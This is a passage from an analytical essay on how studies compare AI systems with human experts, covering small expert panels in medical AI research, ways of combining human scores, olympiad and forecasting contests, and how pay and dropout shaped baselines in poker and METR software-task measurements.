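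The British sample is small for measuring sensitivity, which depends only on the 414 of the 25,856 women who had cancer. A sensitivity of 65% measured on 414 cancers has a standard error of about 2.3 points, nearly as large as the 2.7-point improvement. Comparing the system and the doctors on the same women makes the improvement somewhat more certain, but McKinney and colleagues still claimed only non-inferiority on sensitivity, meaning that the system was not worse than the doctors by more than a margin fixed in advance. Their claim of superiority in Britain was about false alarms, which they measured on more than 25,000 women without cancer.

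McKinney and colleagues also ran a reader study in which six American radiologists judged 500 of the American cases. The system had an AUC of 0.740 and the radiologists averaged 0.625, a gap of 0.115 (95% confidence interval 0.055 to 0.175). The system beat each of the six. The multi-reader multi-case analysis treated both readers and cases as random, so the interval applies to similar radiologists as well as to these six.

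The gap was so large that six readers were enough to detect it. The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.03, so a true gap of 0.05 would have reached significance only about 37% of the time. The radiologists' average of 0.625 is also low, not far above guessing. That may be partly because a case counted as cancer if a diagnosis followed within 27 months of the mammogram, and some of those tumors may not have been visible yet. The cases were selected and hard, so the size of the gap may not carry over to ordinary screening.

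In October 2020, Benjamin Haibe-Kains and more than twenty other scientists objected in *Nature* that McKinney and colleagues had not released their code or described the training in enough detail for others to reproduce it. McKinney and colleagues responded by publishing more details of their methods. Outsiders could not check the system on readers and cases of their own, but the objection did not show that the result was wrong.

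### Two reviews of the early studies

CheXNet's comparison with four radiologists was typical of the field. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies up to June 2019 that compared clinicians with deep learning, the kind of neural network behind CheXNet, at reading medical images. Among the 81 studies it found that were not randomized trials, the median number of experts was four, and half of the studies had between two and nine. The median test set had 337 cases. Nine of the 81 were prospective, meaning the researchers collected new cases for the purpose, and only six tested the AI in a working clinic.

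About 44% of the cases in a typical test set had the disease, so a typical study measured sensitivity with four experts and about 148 diseased patients. With the variances from the worked example above, this gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the four experts contribute more than half of the variance.

Few of the researchers seem to have planned for this, since only 14 of the 81 studies reported calculating the sample size they needed. Nagendran and colleagues rated 58 of the 81 as having a high risk of bias, most often because of the analysis, where one of the main faults was too few participants. Yet 61 abstracts reported that the AI was at least comparable to clinicians, including 23 that reported it was superior. None of those 23 added that prospective trials were still necessary.

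The other large review, *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (2019), by Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues, covered much the same literature but was more favorable to AI. Of the 82 studies it found, 25 tested the AI on data from outside the sample used to build it, and only 14 of those 25 compared the AI and the clinicians on the same cases. In those 14, the AI had a pooled sensitivity of 87.0%, compared with 86.4% for the clinicians, and a pooled specificity of 92.5%, compared with 90.5%. Liu and colleagues concluded that the two were equivalent.

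The data are a little weak for a claim of equivalence. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 79.9% to 91.0% for the clinicians and from 83.0% to 90.2% for the AI, so a true gap of several percentage points in either direction would fit the data. The analysis also took the most accurate result from each study, which can overstate the accuracy of both. Liu and colleagues stressed that few studies had made a proper comparison. Prospective studies in real clinical settings were rare here too, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, and only four studies gave the clinicians the extra patient information they would normally have.

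In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre, one expert put the share of valid studies below one in a thousand and concluded that almost all published work on AI for medical imaging "can be safely ignored". A share that small is possible only if the total includes the 31,587 records that Liu and colleagues' search returned, most of which had nothing to do with comparing AI and clinicians. Of the 82 studies that qualified for the review, 14, or about one in six, compared AI and clinicians on the same cases with outside data.

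### Language models against clinicians

Since 2023, most of the attention has moved from image classifiers to general language models, which can suggest a diagnosis from a written description of a patient. Sample sizes have not improved. Shan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, reviewed 30 comparisons published from 2023 to early 2025, with a total of 4,762 cases. The typical size of a study can be calculated from their tables.

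| | Nagendran and colleagues: image classifiers, up to 2019 | Shan and colleagues: language models, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 81 | 30 |
| Median number of clinicians | 5 | 3 |
| Median number of test cases | 337 | about 58 |
| Studies with a high risk of bias | 72% | 67% |

Of the 30 language-model studies, 28 report the number of clinicians, and only 11 of those meet Hillis and Schartz's minimum of four. A written case takes longer to work through than an X-ray, which partly explains the smaller test sets. The two reviews also cover different kinds of tasks, so the table doesn't show that standards fell.

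Some of the 30 studies had many cases but very few experts, or the reverse. The one with the most cases, on diseases of the blood vessels in the retina, had 1,226 cases but only two ophthalmologists. Another had 32 neonatal nurse practitioners, but they judged only six cases. With the variances from the worked example, the uncertainty with two readers is at least ±45 points however many cases they read, and the standard error with six cases is about 10 points however many nurses take part.

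Shan and colleagues found that the clinicians were more accurate in 20 of the 30 studies and the language models in 10. This count treats a near-tie, such as the model's 50.4 against the specialists' 50.3 in one study of glaucoma and retina cases, the same as a clear win. Shan and colleagues also pooled the 18 studies that measured how often the first diagnosis was correct. The clinicians were again more accurate, although the results differed between studies by much more than chance would explain. The models were mostly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far behind those of late 2026, so the finding is weak evidence of how current models would compare.

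Newer reviews describe similar weaknesses. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (2026) covers 31 studies, of which 35% had inadequate samples and 39% had no comparison with experts. In 77%, there was no blinding, so the people judging the answers could know which came from the AI. Most studies also put each question to the model only once and so could not measure how much its answers varied, the same gap that Zech and colleagues exposed for CheXNet. In radiology, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that studies of large language models were insufficiently reported (*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*).

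Samples of experts are larger for AI tools that go through more formal testing. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* (2025) reviewed cancer algorithms that had passed a test on outside data and found an average of 12 clinicians per model. One study with 109 clinicians raises that average, so the typical number is probably lower. But the average in Shan and colleagues' language-model studies is only about seven, and it also includes a few large groups.

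Multi-reader multi-case analysis is also now common in studies of AI as an aid to radiologists. For *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025), researchers in Singapore recruited 17 readers for 500 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and cited Hillis and Schartz's advice to justify the number of readers. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026) treats both readers and cases as random. Both studies compare the same doctors with and without AI. Studies that compare a language model with doctors lack this pairing and need more readers, but they usually have fewer.

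## Which humans are chosen and how their scores are combined

Recruiting more experts makes their average score more precise, but researchers must still choose whether to compare the AI with that average, the best expert's score or a pooled score. The best score tends to rise as the panel grows, because each added expert may be exceptional.

Readers can't tell much about who took part from the word "expert." The poker program DeepStack played against self-declared professionals, and some medical studies give generalists cases that would normally go to a specialist.

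### Average, best and pooled scores

If experts' abilities follow a normal distribution, the best of n experts lies a predictable distance above the average. For two experts, the better score equals their average plus half the gap between them. The gap is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation √2 times that of a single expert, and its average size is √(2/π) times its own standard deviation. Half the gap therefore averages √2 × √(2/π) / 2 = 1/√π, or about 0.56 standard deviations. Numerical calculation gives 0.85 for three experts, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

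Suppose experts answer 70% of a set of yes/no questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between experts, and an AI system answers 80% correctly. The system is then more accurate than 84% of experts.

| Human baseline (% correct) | 2 experts | 5 experts | 10 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Best expert | 75.6 | 81.6 | 85.4 |
| Majority vote (a coin breaks ties) | 70 | 83.7 | 90.1 |

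The AI beats the average expert however many take part. It beats the better of two experts but loses to the best of five and to a vote of five. The figures for the vote assume that experts make their mistakes independently. Experts with similar training tend to make the same mistakes, so voting usually improves accuracy less in practice.

The best score on a test also includes luck. If the test has only 20 questions, chance adds about as much variance to an expert's score as differences in ability do. The best of five experts would then score about 86 on average, but half of their lead over the group average of 70 would be luck, so they would average about 78 on new questions. An AI with a true accuracy of 80% would usually score lower than this expert on the original test, despite being more accurate. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the best expert on one set of questions and measuring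 that person on another.

### Atari and the language tests

Human baselines for video games can differ widely. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) described DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. The human baseline was one professional games tester, who practiced each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes. The researchers set random play at 0% and the tester at 100%, and counted 75% or more as human-level. DQN reached that level on 29 games.

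In Breakout, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, so DQN's result was

(401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 1,327%.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) proposed comparing programs with human world records instead. The record for Breakout is 864, and DQN scores 46% on a scale where that record is 100%. The researchers found that the strongest programs of 2019 were still far below the record on most games, and they questioned earlier claims of superhuman play.

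A world record is a demanding baseline because it is the best result from a very large number of players over decades, and record attempts had no five-minute limit. But a single tester's score is weak evidence of how well the best humans can play. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the standard human baseline on all 57 Atari games in the usual test set. By 2023 an agent had passed 24 of the world records, according to *Learnable Behavior Control* by Fan and colleagues. By then the standard baseline no longer distinguished the best programs from one another.

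Language researchers combined human scores in inconsistent ways during the same years. Besides SuperGLUE, Declerck and colleagues reviewed SQuAD, a test in which people and programs answer questions about Wikipedia articles. For the first version, its makers took one worker's answer to each question as the human answer and used the other workers' answers as the key. For the second, they collected about five answers per question and took the majority vote. The best system beat the single worker by 8.3 points on the first version and the majority vote by 4.1 on the second. The two versions had different questions, so the majority vote may not explain the whole difference, but Declerck and colleagues think the first method probably underestimated people.

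SuperGLUE also used inconsistent criteria for choosing people. On six of its ten tests, workers had to do at least as well as the median worker in a training round. On another, they had to score at least 65% on 20 practice examples. On a test about word meanings, the annotators were not dictionary experts and received no list of the possible senses. Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing every annotator's individual answers so other researchers can recalculate the average, best and worst scores.

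### The 2026 olympiads

More recent comparisons use people with proven skill. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest in which secondary-school students work alone on six 100-point problems over two five-hour sessions. Organizers give gold medals to about the top twelfth of contestants, so the gold threshold depends on the problems and the other contestants. It fell from 438.3 points in 2025 to 361.12 in 2026.

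*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that attempted the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics problems during the contest, before the organizers made them public. The system scored 535.4. The highest score among the nearly 400 human contestants was 498.27, by Xu Qiwen of China, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

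A gold medal is a much weaker standard than first place. In a normal distribution, the top twelfth begins about 1.4 standard deviations above the average, while the best of 400 people is about 3 above it. In 2026, a score of 450 would have beaten the gold threshold by 89 points but fallen 48 short of Xu's. An earlier version of NVIDIA's system averaged 502 on the 2025 problems, well above that year's gold threshold, but Ficek and colleagues say they know of no AI system that outscored the top contestant on any IOI problem set before 2026.

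The live score came from a single run. Ficek and colleagues later ran a more general version of the system five times on the 2026 problems. Its average score was 521.72, above Xu's, but the scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one run would have lost to Xu. The NVIDIA system followed the contestants' limits on time, internet access and number of submissions, but IOI officials did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings. It also used up to 760 graphics processors and generated as many as 1,800 candidate solutions per problem, from which it submitted at most 50. Ficek and colleagues describe the comparison as equal in time and submission limits, but not in resources.

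There is good evidence that the system outperformed the best contestant. This does not show that it is better than the best human programmers, because the contest is only for secondary-school students. The International Collegiate Programming Contest is for university students, who compete in teams of three. At its 2025 world finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, and the best team solved 11.

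The average score of medalists can also serve as a baseline. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares AI with the mean scores of all contestants and of gold medalists on three past IOI problems. For the 2024 problem, these means cover 366 contestants and 34 gold medalists. The human scores combine each contestant's best results across all submissions, while the AI had one submission per run, so the comparison favors the humans.

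A threshold can also make a small difference look decisive. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that another NVIDIA system officially took part in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 30 of 42 points, one more than the gold cutoff. It earned full marks on four problems, worth 28 points, and one point on each of the other two. Without those two points, it would have missed gold.

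### The best attempt in TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), published in October by P-Zero Research, deliberately compares AI with the best human expert. It tests one part of AI research, choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. Its eight problems include choosing the training data for a language model. The participant, human or AI, describes each experiment, and a separate AI agent writes the code and runs it. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing time on one graphics processor.

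Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each problem, three on average. The baseline is the best human attempt on each problem, so it combines the work of different people and is probably higher than any one of them would have scored across all eight problems. If ability on a problem is normally distributed, the best of three experts is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

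The 20 AI models had no such advantage. Jaffe and Sherburn averaged each model's six attempts at each problem. The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing time to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result relative to the best expert (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31) |
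| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 (0.91 to 1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 (0.94 to 1.32) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 (0.80 to 1.37) |

Opus 5.5 beat the experts' best attempts on both measures. It needed less than half the computing time to match them, but its improvement over a simple starting solution, ignoring computing time, was only 14% larger than the best expert's (last column). Opus 4.8 fell slightly short of the experts' best on the compute multiplier, but it might well have beaten a baseline made from the average attempt.

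Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the intervals by resampling the problems and the models' attempts but not the human attempts, so the intervals leave out variation in the human attempts. This means the result applies to these 24 researchers, much as CheXNet's result applied to its four radiologists. The best score among three experts typically varies by about 0.75 standard deviations from one panel to the next. Averaging over eight problems cuts this to about 0.26, but using ten experts per problem would also have raised the baseline from 0.85 to 1.54 standard deviations above the average.

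Cost, however, favors the model. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt, including salary. A laboratory could therefore run the model 32 times for the price of one human attempt and keep the best result.

### Why two forecasting contests disagree

Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, ran two contests in the summer of 2026 whose results seem to contradict each other. The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone, and people and bots (automated AI forecasters) compete individually. AI systems took the top two places, and no AI had won before, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, September 2026). In the other contest, part of a series called FutureEval, Metaculus compared the pooled forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of the ten best bots.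 Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, with a p-value of 0.935.

The Cup rewards the best individual result on only about fifty questions, so the order at the top depends heavily on luck. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the source for that count, reports that people took the first two places in the previous Cup and a bot came third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places on August 20. If those ten forecasters were equally good, bots would take both top places in 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%, of contests, and people would do so just as often. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, regards AI forecasters as close to the best humans, and the standings fit that view better than they fit a clear lead for either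 side.

The choice of people affects a bot's rank as much as its position at the top. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the results of basic bots that Metaculus runs itself:

| Metaculus Cup | Bot's place | Among all people entered | Among people who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th | 37th of 551 (top 7%) | 37th of 51 (top 73%) |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd | 23rd of 539 (top 4%) | 23rd of 42 (top 55%) |
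| Spring 2026 | 33rd | 33rd of 1,130 (top 3%) | 33rd of 54 (top 61%) |

In spring 2026 the bot ranked in the top 3% of all entrants but in the bottom half of the active ones. Although it placed ten spots lower than in the fall, its percentile among all entrants improved because the number of entrants had doubled.

The humans in FutureEval are stronger, since Metaculus selects its professionals for their forecasting records. Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer contest, and that professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Bots led the individual ranking in the Cup, but the people, bots and questions there were different.

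Pooling brings the two sides closer. If each forecaster's error has variance σ² and the errors have correlation ρ with one another, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts cuts the variance by 45%, and averaging a hundred cuts it by only 49.5%. Almost all the benefit comes from the first few forecasters, and adding weaker ones after that can do more harm than good. Metaculus found that in the spring contest, the top bot alone scored 4.51 points below the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below. In the summer, the ten best bots scored 0.26 points below the professionals, but the pooled forecast of all 274 bots scored 12.08 below. A headline about "AI forecasters" could refer to either the ten best bots or all 274.

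Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer. If it had used their scores on the shared questions, the ten would have included the luckiest bots.

The way scores are combined across questions can change how large the winner's lead appears. In the spring, the professional team scored better than the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions. But the bots' wins were often larger, and the professionals' average lead was only 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.37 points in the bots' favor to 4.87 in the professionals'.

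Metaculus warns against calling that result a tie, and the warning applies to the summer as well. A gap of 0.26 points with a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the professionals' true lead could be anywhere from about −6 to +7. For a yes/no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. A 7-point lead means that one team gave the outcome about 7% more probability than the other, for example 64% instead of 60%. The contest was too small to detect a difference that small, but it would have detected the professionals' 20-point lead from the second quarter of 2025. The bots have closed most of that gap within a year.

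Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote in November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The evidence supports this for people who enter the Metaculus Cup. For the professionals as a team, it supports "equal", within a few points, but not "beat". Alexander also cites ForecastBench, a test on which AI models have "likely reached parity" with superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human baseline on ForecastBench is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters from 2024, who have not forecast the questions that the newest models answer.

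## Payment, effort and dropping out

Even well-chosen experts make a weak baseline if they don't try hard. A poker program plays the same way whatever the prize, but people respond to money, boredom and the prospect of losing, so poor motivation usually lowers only the humans' performance. It also leads some participants to quit, and researchers must then decide what to do with their unfinished results.

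### Flat pay, pay per point and prizes for rank

With flat pay, participants earn the same amount whatever their score. Spending another half hour on a hard question earns them nothing extra, so their effort depends on pride, curiosity or a wish to help the researchers. Flat pay also gives them no reason to gamble.

Pay per point rewards each improvement equally. A participant who earns $1 for each right answer will keep working on a question as long as the better chance of getting it right seems worth the effort, so a low rate leads people to stop sooner. Pay per point also neither rewards nor penalizes risk-taking, because cautious and risky strategies with the same average score earn the same on average.

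Rank-based pay gives prizes for finishing ahead of other participants. The expected payoff from extra effort is the size of the prize multiplied by how much the effort raises the chance of winning it. That can be a lot of money for someone near the cutoff for a prize, but it is almost nothing for someone far behind.

Prizes for rank also encourage people who are behind to gamble. Suppose a poker player expects to finish 100 mbb per hand short of a prize, and luck typically moves the final result by 100 mbb per hand. The player has a 16% chance of the prize. A wilder style that lowers the average result by 20 mbb per hand but doubles the effect of luck raises that chance to 27%, although it would reduce the player's average earnings if pay were per point. A player who expects to finish 100 mbb per hand above the line has a reason to avoid the wilder style, which would cut the chance of a prize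 from 84% to 66%.

In 1987 the economists Clive Bull, Andrew Schotter and Keith Weigelt compared prizes for rank with pay per unit of output in a laboratory, where participants chose how much costly effort to make. With prizes, the average choice came close to what economic theory predicts, but choices varied much more from person to person than with pay per unit. A human baseline from people competing for prizes may therefore include both people who tried very hard and people who hardly tried.

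Researchers often combine schemes. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with help from AI. Researchers reported a bonus in 52 of them. In one study, participants earned an extra $5 for accuracy above 65%, which gives a participant stuck at 50% no reason to continue. In another, they gained 5 cents for a correct prediction and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. In a third, the two participants who made the most virtual money received large bonuses, which is rank-based pay. Researchers rarely explained how they chose the amounts.

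### How much pay changes test scores

Uri Gneezy, John List and colleagues tested the effect of money on effort in *Measuring Success in Education* (2019). High-school students in the United States and Shanghai took a 25-question mathematics test drawn from PISA, the international comparison of school systems. Just before the test, the researchers surprised some of them with an envelope of cash, worth $25 in the American schools, and said they would take back $1 for each wrong or missing answer. Because the students had no time to prepare, the money could change only how hard they tried.

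The American students' scores rose substantially. They attempted more questions, especially near the end, and got more of them right. The Shanghai students' scores did not change, presumably because they were already trying hard. Gneezy and colleagues estimated that the same effect on the real test would add 22 to 24 points to the American average and lift the country from 36th to 19th in the 2012 mathematics ranking. Some of the gap between the two groups on the test without stakes therefore came from a difference in effort rather than ability.

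PISA scores have a standard deviation of about 100, so the gain was roughly 0.23 standard deviations. In the invented test from the opening section, specialists' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so an effect of that size would add about 3.5 points to their average and remove almost half of the AI's 8-point lead. The comparison is only illustrative, because teenagers taking a test that doesn't count may respond to money more than specialists whose reputations are at stake.

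Paying people a little for each right answer can lead to worse results than paying them nothing extra. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini paid 160 Israeli students a fee to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students who received only the fee got about 28 right, while those who also earned a tenth of a shekel (a few US cents) per right answer got 23. The average was 35 at one shekel per right answer and 34 at three shekels. One common explanation is that a trivial sum makes people see the task as a badly paid job instead of a favor.

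Evidence from studies of people and AI is thinner. Only 12 of the 97 studies that Kaur and colleagues reviewed discuss how pay may have affected their results, and the few that deliberately varied pay had mixed results. In one, rewards affected how much participants over-relied on the AI. In another, the amount at stake had no effect on participants' trust in the AI, though the study tested only a narrow range of stakes. The tasks and measures differed, so neither result is strong evidence on whether higher pay makes experts more accurate.

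### The DeepStack match

Computer scientists in Canada and the Czech Republic built DeepStack, a program that plays heads-up no-limit hold'em. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (*DeepStack*, 2017) tested it in November and December 2016 against 33 players from 17 countries. The International Federation of Poker recruited the players through its national member organizations, and the researchers accepted people who described themselves as professionals when they registered. Unlike Libratus's opponents, these players did not specialize in the two-player game.

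Each player had four weeks to complete 3,000 hands online. The top three players won 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars, and nobody else earned anything. Moravčík and colleagues ranked the players by their AIVAT results, which remove known luck, and explained these rules at registration.

Only 11 of the 33 players completed their hands, and one of those finished late and went unranked. In total, the players completed 44,852 of the planned 99,000 hands. DeepStack won by 492 ± 220 mbb per hand in chips and by 486 ± 40 after the correction for luck (95% intervals). Both margins are nearly ten times what counts as sizable. Against the 11 who finished, the corrected margin was 394. DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The exception was Martin Sturc, the first-prize winner, who lost by 70 ± 119.

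The correction changed who won prize money. Dmitry Lesnoy finished 87 mbb per hand ahead of DeepStack in chips, the second-best raw result among the ranked players, but came eighth after the correction, with an estimated loss of 411. Prakshat Shrimankar, who was 174 behind in chips, took the third prize. Ranking by corrected results also weakened the incentive to gamble, since a lucky run of cards no longer helped. Some incentive remained because AIVAT does not remove the luck that comes from the human player's own choices.

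The published results for each player show how the margin varied with how long people stayed.

| Players | Number | Hands | DeepStack's corrected margin (mbb per hand, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize winners | 3 | 9,000 | 112 ± 62 |
| Others who completed 3,000 hands | 8 | 24,000 | 500 ± 52 |
| Stopped after 516 to 1,901 hands | 7 | 9,185 | 869 ± 120 |
| Stopped after 7 to 456 hands | 15 | 2,667 | 307 ± 158 |

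Together, the 22 players who stopped early lost 742 mbb per hand, close to the 750 a player would lose by folding every hand. The worst results came from players who left after hundreds of hands. Those who left sooner lost about as much as those who finished, within the uncertainty of a small sample. Discouragement explains only some of the quitting, because two of the seven players in the third row were ahead when they stopped.

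### What the players could expect to earn

The prizes add up to 8,750 Canadian dollars. An entrant with no reason to expect to do better or worse than the other 32 could count on 8,750/33, or about $265, on average. The players took an average of 37.4 seconds of thinking time per hand, so 3,000 hands required

3,000 × 37.4 / 3,600 ≈ 31 hours.

The expected pay was therefore about $8.50 an hour, or about $7 if we include the 7.2 seconds per hand that DeepStack needed. A professional who wins 50 mbb per hand at a table with a $10 big blind earns 50 cents a hand, or about $48 an hour at the same pace.

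These figures are rough. Players could use up to four tables at once, though few used more than two. The recorded times include periods when a player was busy at another table, so the real hours were fewer and the hourly pay higher. The $265 figure also assumes that everyone would finish. Most didn't, so the organizers ended up paying about $19 for each recorded hour of human thinking, which nobody could have known in advance.

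The average also doesn't show how unevenly the scheme spread the incentive. The three winners earned about $160, $80 and $40 an hour, which is decent pay. Only 31 mbb per hand separated third place from fourth, so players near the top had a good reason to concentrate. A player losing 800 mbb per hand after a thousand hands faced another 20 hours of play with almost no chance of a prize, so quitting was the sensible choice.

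### What Libratus's and Pluribus's opponents earned

Later poker matches paid much better. The four specialists who played Libratus in January 2017 shared $200,000. Each received at least $20,000, according to Communications of the ACM, and the organizers divided the remaining $120,000 based on how much better each player did than the worst of the four. Dong Kim finished first, and Jason Les, who came last, would have received only the minimum.

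During the match, Fortune (2017) reported that the players would share the money if they won, but they lost and still received it. Les joked in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* that losing to strong players usually costs a lot, but "at least I'm not losing any money."

Fortune gives the planned hours as 11 a.m. to 7 p.m. for 20 days, or 160 hours. The players therefore earned about $310 an hour on average, and the worst performer earned $125. The pool was fixed, so the four couldn't earn more as a group by beating Libratus, and each could earn more only by doing better than the others. Helping a teammate was against a player's financial interest, yet Noam Brown, one of the program's creators, described the four as "studying and strategizing together throughout the event." That suggests they cared about the result for reasons besides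 money.

For the main Pluribus test, Brown and Sandholm divided $50,000 among the professionals. Each was guaranteed $0.40 a hand and could earn as much as $1.60 a hand by playing well. In the second test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each received $2,000 for 5,000 hands, and whichever of them did better against the program earned another $2,000.

| Match | Total pay | Guaranteed pay per hand | Average pay per hand |
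|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, 33 entrants | 8,750 Canadian dollars | None | 0.20 Canadian dollars |
| Libratus, four specialists | $200,000 | $0.67 | $1.67 |
| Pluribus, five professionals at a time | $50,000 | $0.40 | $1.00 |
| Pluribus, Elias and Ferguson | $6,000 | $0.40 | $0.60 |

The bonus went to whichever of Elias and Ferguson did better, so a player who fell behind might have been tempted to take risks. Brown and Sandholm give two reasons why neither had an incentive to do so. AIVAT removed much of the luck, and neither man knew how the other was doing, or even who the other was. The second reason is stronger, because a player who doesn't know the standings can't tell whether he needs to catch up, and against an equal opponent, added luck leaves his chance of winning at 50%.

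But luck largely decided who won the prize, since the gap between the two men was well within the remaining noise. The bonus could still motivate them, because each player needed only to believe that good play would improve his chances.

### Did weak motivation inflate DeepStack's margin?

The DeepStack match may be weak evidence of the program's strength, because the players were badly paid and may not have tried. Two of the 11 finishers lost about 1,000 mbb per hand, more than they would have lost by folding every hand, and so did some of those who quit. Professionals who were concentrating and suited to the game should rarely lose that much. Players who had lost hope of a prize had no financial reason to concentrate, and their hands make up much of the total.

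The opposite reading is that the margin was too large for motivation to matter. The finishers lost an average of 394 mbb, about eight times what professionals regard as a sizable margin, and poor effort would have to account for all of that loss to erase the AI's advantage. Even the prize winners, who had the best reason to try, lost by 112 ± 62 mbb. Moravčík and colleagues awarded the prizes based on results, so this group probably benefited from some luck that AIVAT did not remove, and its true deficit was, if anything, larger.

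Motivation is a poor explanation for why DeepStack won, because the players with money within reach also lost, but it is a plausible explanation for part of the margin. The prize winners lost by 112, which is less than a quarter of the headline 486 and close to the 147 by which Libratus beat its well-paid specialists. The programs were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it makes 486 look like a bad estimate of DeepStack's lead over strong, motivated opponents.

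The data also don't rule out that a player could hold DeepStack to a draw, since Sturc's interval runs from a win of 49 mbb per hand to a loss of 189. The spread in the other players' results reflects differences in both skill and effort, and the match had no higher-paid group that would separate the two.

Moravčík and colleagues ran one test of DeepStack that did not depend on anyone's motivation. They had it play against local best response, a program that uses the probabilities of its opponent's actions to search for ways to exploit that opponent. Local best response won more than 3,000 mbb per hand from each of several programs that had entered the annual computer poker competition, but lost more than 350 to DeepStack. The test gives only a lower limit on how much a perfect opponent could win, so it doesn't prove that DeepStack had no weaknesses. It does show that DeepStack's strength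 didn't come only from careless human play.

### Quitting and the clock in software tasks

The unfinished DeepStack matches are censored results, meaning that the participant stopped before the final value was known. Censoring is a bigger problem when the human baseline is a time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates each system by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the system is predicted to have a 50% chance of success. Errors in the human times therefore directly affect the AI's rating.

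For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to measure how long tasks take people. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and try to finish as quickly as possible. METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. This average suits data in which a few people take several times as long as the rest.

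The pay combines all three kinds of scheme. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), participants earn $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour. One bonus rewards success and grows with the time spent, so people who succeed slowly don't lose out. The other goes to whoever finishes a task fastest. METR describes the arrangement as pushing the measured times toward the shortest that people can manage.

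METR leaves people who give up out of its average completion time. In HCAST, the largest source of its tasks, 61% of human attempts succeeded, so about four in ten contributed no time. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* says that METR allowed or encouraged people to drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and that most attempts effectively ended at eight hours. Dropping a task makes sense for participants, who can earn a success bonus on another one, but it removes the longest times from the data.

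In an invented example, five engineers would need 2, 4, 6, 12 and 24 hours to complete a task, but the test stops after eight hours, so only the first three finish.

| Treatment of the two unfinished attempts | Estimated task length (hours) |
|---|---|
| Let them finish | 6.7 |
| Leave them out | 3.6 |
| Count each as 8 hours | 5.0 |
| Treat each as "more than 8 hours" in a statistical model | 6.2 |

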